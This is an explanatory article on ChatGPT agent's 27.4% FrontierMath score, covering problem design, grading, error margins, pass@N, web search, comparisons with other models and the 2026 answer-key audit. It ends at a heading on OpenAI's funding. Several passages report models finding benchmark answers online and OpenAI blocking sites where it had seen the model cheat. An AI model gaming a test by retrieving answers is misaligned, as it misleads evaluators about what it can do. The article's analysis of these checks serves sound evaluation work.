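# ChatGPT agent's 27.4% score on FrontierMath (July 2025)

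## What FrontierMath tests and what OpenAI announced

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to measure how well AI systems do mathematics. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and reported that it had answered 27.4% of the private problems in FrontierMath's base set. That is about 80 problems out of 290, averaged over repeated attempts. OpenAI ran the test and Epoch graded the answers, according to a footnote in OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

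### Who wrote the problems, and why most of them are secret

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 because existing mathematics tests had become too easy. The best models already scored above 90% on two popular ones, GSM-8K and MATH. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that six leading models each solved no more than 2% of the new problems, even though they could write and run Python code.

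More than 60 mathematicians worked with Epoch on the problems, including professors and question writers for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. The subjects range from number theory and real analysis, where a problem may need heavy computation, to abstract parts of algebraic geometry and category theory. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch showed some of the research-level problems to Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both winners of the Fields Medal. Tao thought that someone without expertise in the area would need a graduate student from a nearby field, a modern AI and a lot of algebra software to solve them. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Both saw problems from the top of the range, so their remarks are a poor guide to the average problem.

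Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate was much too low. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems.

Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A language model learns from text, much of it from the web, and if that text includes a problem and its solution, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers the solution. Researchers call this contamination. A model with a web browser can also look up an answer during the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released at launch, warns that retrieving answers would inflate a score beyond what the model can work out on its own.

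Because the problems are secret, outsiders cannot examine them to judge what a given score means. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former IMO silver medallist complained in early 2025 of having no idea what to conclude if a model scored 60%. In the comments, a member of Epoch's team conceded that keeping the problems private made the results harder for the public to interpret, and wondered whether the privacy was worth the trouble.

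### Why the answers are numbers

Mathematicians mostly write proofs, and checking a proof takes an expert's time. FrontierMath avoids this by requiring answers that a program can check: a whole number, a matrix, or an exact expression written in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who helped write some of the later problems, credits this restriction with making a benchmark of this size possible. He contrasts FrontierMath with First Proof, a project that releases ten problems at a time and has people check full proofs.

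Random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, and a model may find a small whole number by trying a few cases. Epoch therefore asked for problems whose answers are large numbers or complicated objects, which someone who has not done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing. Reviewers checked that each problem met this requirement. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) puts the score from random guessing at about zero.

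Lucky guesses are easier to rule out than shortcuts. A solver might work out the first few cases, spot a pattern and use it to compute the large number without knowing why the pattern holds. The olympiad coordinator Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in a blog post also titled *FrontierMath*, had the impression that the organisers ruthlessly rejected problems that could be solved this way. Contributors seem to have been less consistent about this. One of them, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint, but noted that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, admitted he had not fully taken in the requirement.

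Chen also explains how the format can test serious mathematics. An olympiad problem should require a new idea but little calculation and no specialist knowledge, because contestants have only pencil and paper. FrontierMath problems also require insight, but they can involve extensive calculation and specialist knowledge. Their writers assume the solver has a computer and a library, so they can set problems that require a working algorithm instead of a written proof. Chen grants that the algorithm is an imperfect substitute.

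### The tiers

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the web page for the version in use in July 2025, counts 350 problems, divided as follows.

| Set | Public | Private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (base set) | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Tier 4 | 2 | 48 | 50 |

FrontierMath's tiers rank problems by difficulty. Tiers 1–3 run from advanced undergraduate work to early research, although Yang-Hui He puts the upper end a little lower, at the beginning of graduate study. Tier 4 is a separate set of research-level problems that Epoch added in 2025. OpenAI's 27.4% score covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, not Tier 4. The public problems are illustrations, and Epoch excludes them from its published scores unless it says otherwise.

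A percentage score on the base set therefore combines results on quite different kinds of problems. In the easiest of the first five samples Epoch released, the solver must count the points on a curve over a finite number system. For anyone who knows the Weil conjectures, a famous group of results about such counts, the rest is mostly routine. In another sample, the solver must find a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed geometric property.

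### One public problem, step by step

A public sample problem by the number theorist Ken Ono, which Yang-Hui He reproduces, shows how a FrontierMath question about abstract mathematics can have a single number as its answer. The problem is from Tier 4, so it is harder than those used for the 27.4% score, but its answer takes the same form.

The solver begins by looking for a prime number, the smallest one that passes four tests. Call it p.

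1. The number −p must be the discriminant, a kind of identifying number, of the number system made by adding the square root of −p to the ordinary fractions.
2. That system has a "class number", which measures how badly unique factorisation into primes fails there. The class number must itself be a prime, and at least 5. Call it c.
3. The powers of c must run through every non-zero remainder on division by p. (Mathematicians say that c is a primitive root modulo p.)
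4. The curve Y² = X³ − p²X must have only three points whose coordinates are fractions, apart from one "at infinity".

The first prime with a suitable class number is 47, but its curve has infinitely many such points. The primes 131 and 179 meet the condition on the curve and have class number 5, but 5 is not a primitive root modulo either. The first prime that meets every condition is p = 227, with c = 5.

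The problem then defines two functions of a complex number z. F is an infinite sum, one of the "mock theta functions" that Srinivasa Ramanujan described in 1920, and G is an infinite product. The solver must find the number α that F − G + F/G − G/F approaches as z moves down towards the point p/4c, here 227/20. F and G both grow without bound, but their difference approaches a definite value, and the two fractions cancel because both approach 1. A solver who knows the theory of mock theta functions can write α exactly, as a finite sum.

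The last step mainly produces an answer that a program can check. The solver finds the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that has α as a root, evaluates it at 227 and at 5, adds the two values and raises the total to the fourth power. The solver then divides the result by the degree of the polynomial's splitting field (a number system attached to the polynomial), which gives a whole number of about seventy digits. A mistake at any earlier stage, such as stopping the search at 131, would almost certainly produce a different number.

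A program can easily check the answers. In Epoch AI's own set-up, described on its page for the older version, the model submits a short Python function called answer() that takes no input and returns the result. The grading program runs the function for up to 30 seconds and checks whether the result matches the stored solution. A match earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. A solver who makes a mistake only in the final division of Ono's problem therefore scores the same as one who never started.

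A solver doesn't need a proof to earn the point. Epoch's standard prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. In Ono's problem, a solver could take the behaviour of F − G on trust from a textbook or from numerical experiments and still be marked correct. This is one source of disagreement about FrontierMath. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its author's experience of helping to select problems for contests with numerical answers, where it was surprisingly hard to make the problems creative. The author suspected that many FrontierMath problems, despite the care that went into them, also need fewer ideas than they appear to, but could not see those problems to check.

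The method also depends on the problem and the stored answer being right, and some of the public samples have needed correction. The first sample, on Artin's conjecture about primitive roots, contained a formula that made no sense, which a reader reported after about four months. The problem's author confirmed the mistake and Epoch corrected the text. In January 2026 Epoch corrected the statement of a second public problem, labelled PLD1, although several models had already solved it as printed.

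### ChatGPT agent and its tools

In the system card, OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. The product merged Operator, which could click and type on websites, with deep research, which searched the web and wrote reports. Most of the launch post is about everyday tasks such as planning a trip or updating a spreadsheet, and one short paragraph is about mathematics.

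Three of the agent's tools matter for the score. It has a visual browser, which works with web pages through the screen as a person does, and a text browser, which is faster for plain reading. It also has a terminal, a command line on a virtual computer where it can write and run programs. The terminal is clearly useful for a problem like Ono's, since a few lines of code can search for the prime and handle a seventy-digit number without arithmetic errors.

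A browser can help even though the problems are unpublished. Epoch AI says that FrontierMath contains no pure "look-up" problems, but that some involve adapting fairly obscure existing mathematics. On those problems, a model that can search for the relevant paper has an advantage over one that must rely on its training.

### What OpenAI claimed

In its launch post, OpenAI calls FrontierMath "the hardest known math benchmark" and says that the problems often take experts hours or days. With tools such as a terminal for running code, OpenAI reports, ChatGPT agent reached 27.4% accuracy, "outperforming both previous models by a wide margin". The footnote identifies those models as o3 and o4-mini, both made by OpenAI. Epoch had tested them under different conditions, without a browser.

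In its post, OpenAI compared the agent's FrontierMath score only with scores from its own products, and did not call it "SOTA", short for "state of the art". OpenAI did use that term for the agent's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects, and BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. It also applied the phrase to web browsing and real-world tasks in general.

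Some press coverage described the result imprecisely. Dataconomy's *This is how ChatGPT becomes an agent that can take action* (2025) said OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art performance "across multiple benchmarks" and then listed FrontierMath among the results, which suggests that OpenAI had announced a record in mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT agent to automate multistep browser tasks* (2025) kept to OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini (19.3%) and o3 (10.3%), though it misprinted o3 as "o4". It also called the evaluation an "internal test", which leaves out Epoch's part in the grading.

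## How the 27.4% was measured

OpenAI described the test in a footnote to its launch post. ChatGPT agent made 16 attempts at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. It had its browser and terminal, and could use up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) on each answer. Epoch graded the answers, and the score is the average over all the attempts.

ChatGPT agent attempted each of the 290 problems 16 times, for a total of 4,640 attempts. About 1,270 were correct, an average of about 80 per run through the set. No single run could have scored exactly 27.4%, since 79 correct answers make 27.2% and 80 make 27.6%. OpenAI reported the average across all 16 runs, which is lower than the score of its best run or the share of problems solved at least once.

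The footnote doesn't fully describe the set-up. OpenAI handled the elicitation, meaning it chose the prompt, tools, token limit and number of attempts used to draw out the model's ability. It disclosed all of these except the prompt, whereas Epoch AI publishes the prompt for its own tests. OpenAI also didn't say whether the web pages the agent read counted towards the 128,000-token limit, or how often the agent reached that limit.

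A model can lose points if it reaches the limit. When Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, its score rose from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on only 3% of problems, so luck probably explains some of the rise.

### The margin of error

The score depends partly on chance. The agent might do better or worse on new attempts at the same problems, or on a different 290 problems of the same kind.

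Averaging sixteen attempts per problem removes most of the luck of individual attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt solves a given problem. A second attempt adds the problem to those solved only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p). In figures that Epoch AI published in October 2025, a second attempt raised the share of problems solved by 6.9 percentage points, so p(1 − p) averages about 0.069. This is also the average variance of a single attempt's result. With 4,640 attempts in total, the standard error (the typical deviation due to chance) from the attempts alone is √(0.069/4,640), or about 0.4 points, compared with about 1.5 points for one attempt per problem.

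Repeated attempts don't reduce the error from the choice of problems, because sixteen attempts at one problem provide very little evidence about the next. The relevant sample size is therefore 290, the number of problems. The usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.274 × 0.726/290), or 2.6 points. This is the maximum, reached only if the agent solved each problem either every time or never. Epoch's October figures lower the estimate to about 2.2 points. Treating all 4,640 attempts as independent evidence would give 0.7 points, making the score seem four times as precise as the 2.6-point figure implies.

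*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends answering each question several times to reduce variance, and gives separate formulas for results that come in clusters. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in the agent's system card. It calculated confidence intervals for its safety tests by resampling the attempts on each problem, and warned that such intervals can be too narrow because they don't capture all the variation between problems.

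Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Epoch AI's October analysis gives a margin of error for the agent. For two other models on the same 290 problems, Epoch published margins of 2 points either way for a score of 10% and 3 points for a score of 38%. Both match the usual standard error formula, with each problem counted as one observation. That formula gives the agent a margin of 2.6 points, which rounds to 3, and a 95% interval of about 22% to 33%.

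### Solving a problem at least once

Researchers can also use the same 16 attempts to calculate pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts.

The obvious method is to make N attempts at each problem and count the problems solved, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave what is now the standard estimator. The tester makes a larger number of attempts, n, and counts the correct ones, c. For that problem, the estimate is

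pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of N attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success, and the tester then averages over all the problems.

Suppose the agent solves a problem in 4 of its 16 attempts. For N = 1, the estimate is 1 − 12/16, or 25%. For N = 4, there are 1,820 ways to choose four attempts from the 16, and 495 of them include only the 12 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.75⁴, gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.

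When N = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, the success rate. OpenAI's 27.4% is therefore a pass@1 score, meaning the share of problems the agent would be expected to solve with one try at each.

Epoch AI published pass@N figures for the agent in October 2025, together with figures from its own 32 runs of GPT-5.

| Attempts (N) | Agent, pass@N | Agent, problems solved | GPT-5, pass@N |
|---|---|---|---|
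| 1 | 27% | 80 | 29% |
| 2 | 34% | 99 | 35% |
| 4 | 40% | 117 | 39% |
| 8 | 45% | 130 | 43% |
| 16 | 49% | 142 | 45% |
| 32 | – | – | 46% |

The agent's last figure, 49%, is less reliable than its first. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator assumes that the attempts are independent and that the number of attempts made, n, is reasonably large compared with N. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@N for N up to 100. The agent made only 16, and there is only one way to choose 16 attempts from 16, so the 49% is simply the share of problems it solved at least once.

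### Reliability and reach

The agent solved 142 problems at least once but only about 80 in a typical run. Its reach was much wider than its reliability.

The size of the gap depends on how an agent's successes are spread across the problems. An agent with a 27.4% chance of solving each problem would solve more than 99% of them at least once in 16 attempts. An agent that always solved the same 27.4% of problems and never solved the rest would gain nothing from extra attempts. ChatGPT agent was between these extremes. It solved 142 problems at least once, succeeding in about 9 of 16 attempts on average, and failed every attempt at the other 148.

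Epoch AI advised anyone who wants to use a model on problems like these to look at the single-run score. The higher figures depend on someone recognising the correct answer among the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues describe pass@N as the result when an oracle that already knows how the answers will be graded picks the best attempt. Without an oracle, the gain can be far smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI had the agent run up to eight attempts at once and kept the answer in which it expressed the most confidence, which raised its score only from 41.6% to 44.4%. On FrontierMath, an oracle choosing among eight attempts would have raised the score from 27% to 45%. The comparison is rough because the tests are different.

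Another reason Epoch was interested in pass@N is that if a model can sometimes find the right idea for a problem, a later model is more likely to solve it reliably. This reasoning holds only because guessing hardly ever works on FrontierMath.

Epoch AI found that pass@N rose by less with each doubling of the agent's attempts, by 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and then 4.0 points. If the gains kept shrinking by about a point each time, further doublings would add about 6 more points, for a ceiling of about 55%. Some earlier evidence had suggested that pass@N rises in proportion to the logarithm of N, in which case each doubling would add the same amount and any model would approach 100% with enough attempts.

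That is an extrapolation from four numbers, and 16 failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a problem would fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. Epoch ran a stricter test on GPT-5, giving it another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. GPT-5 solved none of them, but Epoch noted that the experiment couldn't distinguish a tiny chance of success from none. Some of the problems that the agent failed to solve may also have been faulty, given the errors that Epoch corrected in 2026.

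Epoch then pooled all 127 of its runs, which came from several developers' models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57%. The agent's 16 runs alone solved 142 of those. Epoch guessed that even unlimited runs of the same models would solve less than 70% of the problems.

The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, such as the GPT-5 runs and the agent's runs, and found that 140 of the 165 problems had been solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other group had solved, while the agent's 16 runs added 14.

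### What web search contributed

Epoch AI thought web search was the most likely explanation for those 14 problems. It described the agent as the only model in the pool with web search, but the pool also included one run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had web search built in, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. That run added two problems that no other group had solved, which fits Epoch's explanation, though two problems are weak evidence.

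A variant of one public sample problem shows how much work a search can save. The solver has to recognise a function as the "stack-sorting map", which mathematicians have already studied, and then needs a formula that appears in a 2020 paper. A solver who finds the formula there doesn't have to derive it again and has only a straightforward computation left. Epoch AI argued that knowledge can partly replace creativity in this way, because the techniques for FrontierMath problems are often somewhere in the literature, even when the problem's author doesn't know it. An AI model found the formula that one contributor's problem relied on in slides he had written and forgotten, although he believed no one had published it.

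Something similar seems to have happened later on a Tier 4 problem. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a preliminary analysis suggesting that GPT-5.4 Pro found a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and used it to skip much of the intended work.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* considers web search valid because the problems are not public and solvers may look up mathematical papers. Working mathematicians also look up papers. But with search allowed, the 27.4% reflects skill at finding and adapting existing results as well as skill at reasoning, and the published figures don't separate the two.

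The 14 problems give only a rough idea of how much search contributed to the score. If the agent had solved all of them on every attempt, they would make up 4.8 of the 27.4 points, and the true share is probably lower. But search may also have made the agent more reliable on problems that other models could solve without it. Running the agent again without the browser would test this, but OpenAI reported no such comparison for FrontierMath in the launch post or the system card. It did compare results with and without browsing on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research papers, and saw no benefit from browsing.

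### Safeguards against copied answers

Looking up a theorem is different from finding the answer itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents could find some answers online for every benchmark it examined, including answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical set. It recommends private test sets, closed environments that keep answer keys out of reach, and records of each search that auditors can inspect. The main protection here is that FrontierMath's problems are private. OpenAI published no record of the agent's FrontierMath searches in its launch post or system card.

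OpenAI described two safeguards in the launch post, but in a footnote attached to Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked websites where it had previously seen the model cheat. It also had a second model check everything the agent's tools returned for pages whose main purpose was to give the exact answer. If the second model flagged an attempt as suspicious, OpenAI counted it as wrong. A scholarly paper that happened to contain the answer was acceptable, which is close to Epoch's rule for FrontierMath.

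OpenAI's separate footnote on FrontierMath and Epoch's October analysis mention neither safeguard, and the system card doesn't discuss FrontierMath at all. OpenAI may have used the safeguards on FrontierMath, but none of these documents shows that it did. A reader could easily assume that it did, because the footnote about the safeguards opens with a general remark about models that find answers while browsing.

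## How the score compares with those before and after it

In November 2024 the best AI models solved under 2% of FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 one model solved 87% on a corrected version of the benchmark. ChatGPT agent's 27.4% is hard to compare with either result because testers used different problems, tools and amounts of computing. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for the same model sometimes differed by a factor of three.

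The table lists the main scores on Tiers 1–3, or on the smaller collections that grew into them. "Python" marks scores reported with a tool for running Python code and no mention of a browser.

| Date | Model | Score | Run by | Problems | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Six models | Under 2% | Epoch | First 119 | Python |
| Dec 2024 | o3 (before release) | 25.2% | OpenAI | 180 | Not disclosed |
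| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 32% | OpenAI | 180 | Python |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 11% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| Apr 2025 | o3 (released) | 10.3% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| Mid-2025 | o4-mini | 19.3% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| **Jul 2025** | **ChatGPT agent** | **27.4%** | **OpenAI (Epoch graded)** | **290** | **Browser, terminal** |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 26.3% | OpenAI | Not stated | Python |
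| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 pro | 32.1% | OpenAI | Not stated | Python |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | 25–29% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Epoch | 290 | Python |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 40.3% | OpenAI | Tiers 1–3 | Python |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Epoch | 290 | Not stated |
| 2026 | GPT-5 | Probably 55% | Epoch | v2 | Python |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | Epoch | v2 | Python |

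### Two scores for the same model

In the 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath, Elliot Glazer and colleagues reported scores under 2% on the first 119 problems. A month later OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the set, which had grown to 180 problems. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected a model with that score to "crush the IMO". OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored about 10% in Epoch's test. Crouse (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's o3* that the discrepancy revealed gaps in the performance claims.

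OpenAI's and Epoch's scores had also differed earlier for o3-mini, a smaller model. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch ran the public version at the same reasoning setting and got 11%.

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the gaps. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and collects its answer), allowed more computing per problem, or benefited from the different set of problems. The models may also have differed, since OpenAI could test its best internal version while Epoch tested what the public could use. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it.

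The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap for o3-mini. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. If the 290-problem set includes all 58, and o3-mini would have failed every problem Epoch added later, it would still have scored 20%, nearly twice what Epoch measured. Epoch did move ten problems from the private set to the public samples, but even if o3-mini had solved all ten, its score would only fall to 17%. For o3, the same two calculations give 16% and 12%. The second is close enough to 10% that the choice of problems could account for most of that gap, but only if o3 had been very unlucky in which problems Epoch added later.

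The amount of computing power seems to have mattered a great deal. Glazer found o3-mini's reasoning in its high-scoring run extremely long. In a kind of internal dialogue, the model corrected many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it settled on a solution. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. He also noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each included two very different scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's results are close to the lower scores. This suggests that the two organisations largely agreed about how the models performed under ordinary conditions, and that the headline scores came from OpenAI's tests under more generous conditions.

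OpenAI's and Epoch's results differ on how much o3-mini's score dropped on harder problems. OpenAI reported that the model solved more than 28% of the problems in Tier 3, the hardest part of the base set, which is barely below its overall score. Epoch tested it at a medium setting and found that it did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Longer reasoning may explain the difference if it helps most on hard problems, but OpenAI didn't publish enough about its run to confirm this.

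### Was 27.4% a record?

OpenAI avoided calling the agent's 27.4% on FrontierMath a record. If every published score counts, it wasn't one, because OpenAI had already reported 32% for o3-mini.

o3-mini's 32% covers only the first 180 problems, while the agent's 27.4% covers all 290. If o3-mini solved 58 of the first 180, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 20%, if it failed all the others, to 58%, if it solved them all. OpenAI published no o3-mini result on the full set under the conditions that produced the 32%. Among the scores in the table that cover all 290 problems, the best before July 2025 was o4-mini's 19.3%, which the agent clearly beat.

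Some coverage made the advance look much larger. *OpenAI launches a general purpose agent in ChatGPT* (bdtechtube, 2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, gave the previous best score as 6.3%, by o4-mini. That score is probably from Tier 4. Three correct answers out of Tier 4's 48 private problems gives 6.3%, but no number of correct answers out of the base set's 290 rounds to 6.3% (18 gives 6.2% and 19 gives 6.6%). If so, the article compared the agent's score on the base set with o4-mini's score on a much harder one.

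### The launch chart

OpenAI's launch chart showed scores of 27.4% for the agent, 19.3% for o4-mini and 10.3% for o3, or about 80, 56 and 30 problems solved. The three were tested under quite unequal conditions, although SiliconANGLE's statement that OpenAI "had the three algorithms tackle" the benchmark suggests a single experiment under equal conditions.

According to the footnote in OpenAI's post, Epoch ran the tests of o3 and o4-mini itself. Those models could run Python scripts and use up to 100,000 tokens per answer, but they had no browser or terminal. The agent had both and could use up to 128,000 tokens per answer.

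A terminal is more useful for mathematics than the Python tool that Epoch AI describes in its published set-up. Each call to that tool starts afresh, so the model must define its variables again. The tool offers eight specialist libraries besides Python's standard ones. It stops any program after 30 seconds, so a model searching through a very large number of cases has to split the search into short pieces or find a cleverer method. The agent worked on a virtual computer that kept its files from one step to the next, but OpenAI didn't say how long the agent's programs could run.

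ChatGPT agent led o4-mini by 8 points and o3 by 17. It had a newer model, better tools and more tokens, and it was tested by OpenAI, which had an incentive to get a high score from its own product. The chart doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the leads.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published three weeks later, allows a partial check of the launch chart. Its table of results "with python tool only" gives o3 15.8% and o4-mini 15.4%. o3's score is more than 5 points higher than in the launch chart and o4-mini's is about 4 points lower, which puts o3 ahead of o4-mini. OpenAI didn't explain the changes, or state which problems it used or how many attempts each model made.

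The agent led both models by about 12 points on these later figures, but it was only about 2 points above the 25.2% that OpenAI had reported for o3 in December 2024 on the smaller set. It was ahead in both comparisons, so it probably was better at these problems than o3 and o4-mini were with Python alone, though the size of its lead depends heavily on which of OpenAI's figures one uses.

### GPT-5 and the models after it

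GPT-5 nearly matched the agent's score when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. In the same Python-only table, OpenAI gave it 26.3%, about a point below the agent and well within the margin of error. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, scored 22.1%. GPT-5, at least, evidently didn't need a browser to score in this range.

OpenAI's highest score that month was for GPT-5 pro. The company Runbear, which collected the GPT-5 results on its blog, lists it at 32.1% with Python and calls this a notable jump from the agent's 27.4%. Part of the jump may come from extra computing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 pro as a variant that thinks for longer and uses "parallel test-time compute", meaning that it runs several lines of reasoning on a problem at once.

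Epoch AI's tests of GPT-5 show how much settings alone can affect a score. GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with a larger token limit. At the usual limit, raising the reasoning effort from medium to high gave 27%. Epoch had meant to use high effort throughout, but a bug in its software selected medium. The agent scored about the same as GPT-5, and the 4-point range for GPT-5 is nearly as wide as the gap between the agent and GPT-5 pro.

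Later models scored well above both. Epoch AI measured 38% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, up from 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both scores are slightly low because Epoch counted problems as wrong when connection errors stopped the attempt, which affected 10 problems for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI then reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with Python and maximum reasoning effort, and this time called the result a new state of the art. In early 2026, Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release and measured 50%, or about 145 problems.

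In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. A model did, but only after Epoch had changed the test.

### The 2026 audit

When Epoch made that projection, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch reported on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

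Version 2 followed on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5, leaving 295. So 128 of the original 300 problems (43%) had been faulty. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical". A small error in the answer key matters more on FrontierMath than on most exams, because no examiner reads the working and notices that something is wrong. If a problem's author overlooks one case in a count and stores 48,120 as the answer when the true number is 48,121, the grading program gives no point to a model that counts correctly, and only a model that makes the same mistake can score. A missing condition in the problem's wording can have a similar effect, since a model may correctly solve the problem as written and still fail to match the answer the author had in mind.

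Both kinds of error turned up in Tier 4 in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader. Epoch AI rechecked the answers that models had already submitted and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. Another problem was worded incorrectly, so the old answers could not be reused. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved it.

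### An illustration for the agent

The audit makes the agent's 27.4% look low, and a simple calculation suggests by how much. Suppose that no faulty problem ever earned the agent a point. All its successes would then have come from the sound problems, which made up 57% of the set, and its success rate on those would be

27.4% ÷ (1 − 128/300) ≈ 48%

The 48% figure is an illustration, not a corrected score. It assumes that faulty problems yielded no points, which is almost certainly too strong. If 57% of the 290 private problems were sound, there were about 166 sound problems. The models in Epoch's pool had together solved 165 problems by October 2025, so under this assumption they would have solved practically every sound one. Yet a much stronger model still failed 13% of v2 the following June. Some faulty problems must therefore have yielded points, perhaps because a model guessed what the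 author had meant, and the agent's success rate on the sound problems was probably below 48%.

Its score on v2 could be higher than that, because most of the faulty problems were corrected and put back in the set, and the agent might do well on them. GPT-5 is the best comparison, since it and the agent scored about the same on the old version. The same illustrative calculation raises GPT-5's score from 25–29% to 44–51%. Epoch AI's results page *GPT-5* lists 55% in an unlabelled mathematics row directly above the row for Tier 4 (v2). That row is very likely Tiers 1–3 (v2), which would mean that GPT-5 gained somewhat more than the calculation predicts.

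Weaker models appear to have gained even more in proportion. The same row lists a Google model at 25%, and its release date matches that of the Gemini 2.5 Pro version that previously scored 10%. A similar unlabelled row in Epoch AI's *o3* lists that model at 33%, about three times its score in the launch chart. The corrections may not explain all of these gains, because Epoch's current token limit is ten times the one it used for o3 in 2025, and the connection errors had lowered Gemini's earlier score.

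If the agent's score had risen in the same proportion as GPT-5's, it would now be between 52% and 60%, depending on which of GPT-5's old scores is used. Nobody seems to have tested this. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, Epoch calculated v2 scores for "a selection of notable models". The announcements list recent Claude Opus models, with Claude Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models to follow, but don't mention ChatGPT agent. If Epoch kept the agent's old answers, it could regrade them for problems where only the answer key changed. For problems with new wording, someone would have to run the agent again.

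### Scores on version 2

Epoch AI found that v2 raised all models' scores but left their ranking much the same. The errors had therefore distorted the scores more than the ranking, so the agent's rough tie with GPT-5 is probably more reliable than its 27.4% score.

When FrontierMath v2 launched, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on Tiers 1–3 and 83% on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported 98% on Tier 4 for the model of the same name, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems remaining in that tier. Epoch AI's results page for GPT-5 now lists 100% as the best score by any model on Tier 4 (v2), compared with 22% for GPT-5.

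## OpenAI's access to the problems and the outside check

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems in its base set. When it tested ChatGPT agent, it had the text of all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch graded the agent's answers, which rules out only some ways of inflating a score.

### How the funding came to light

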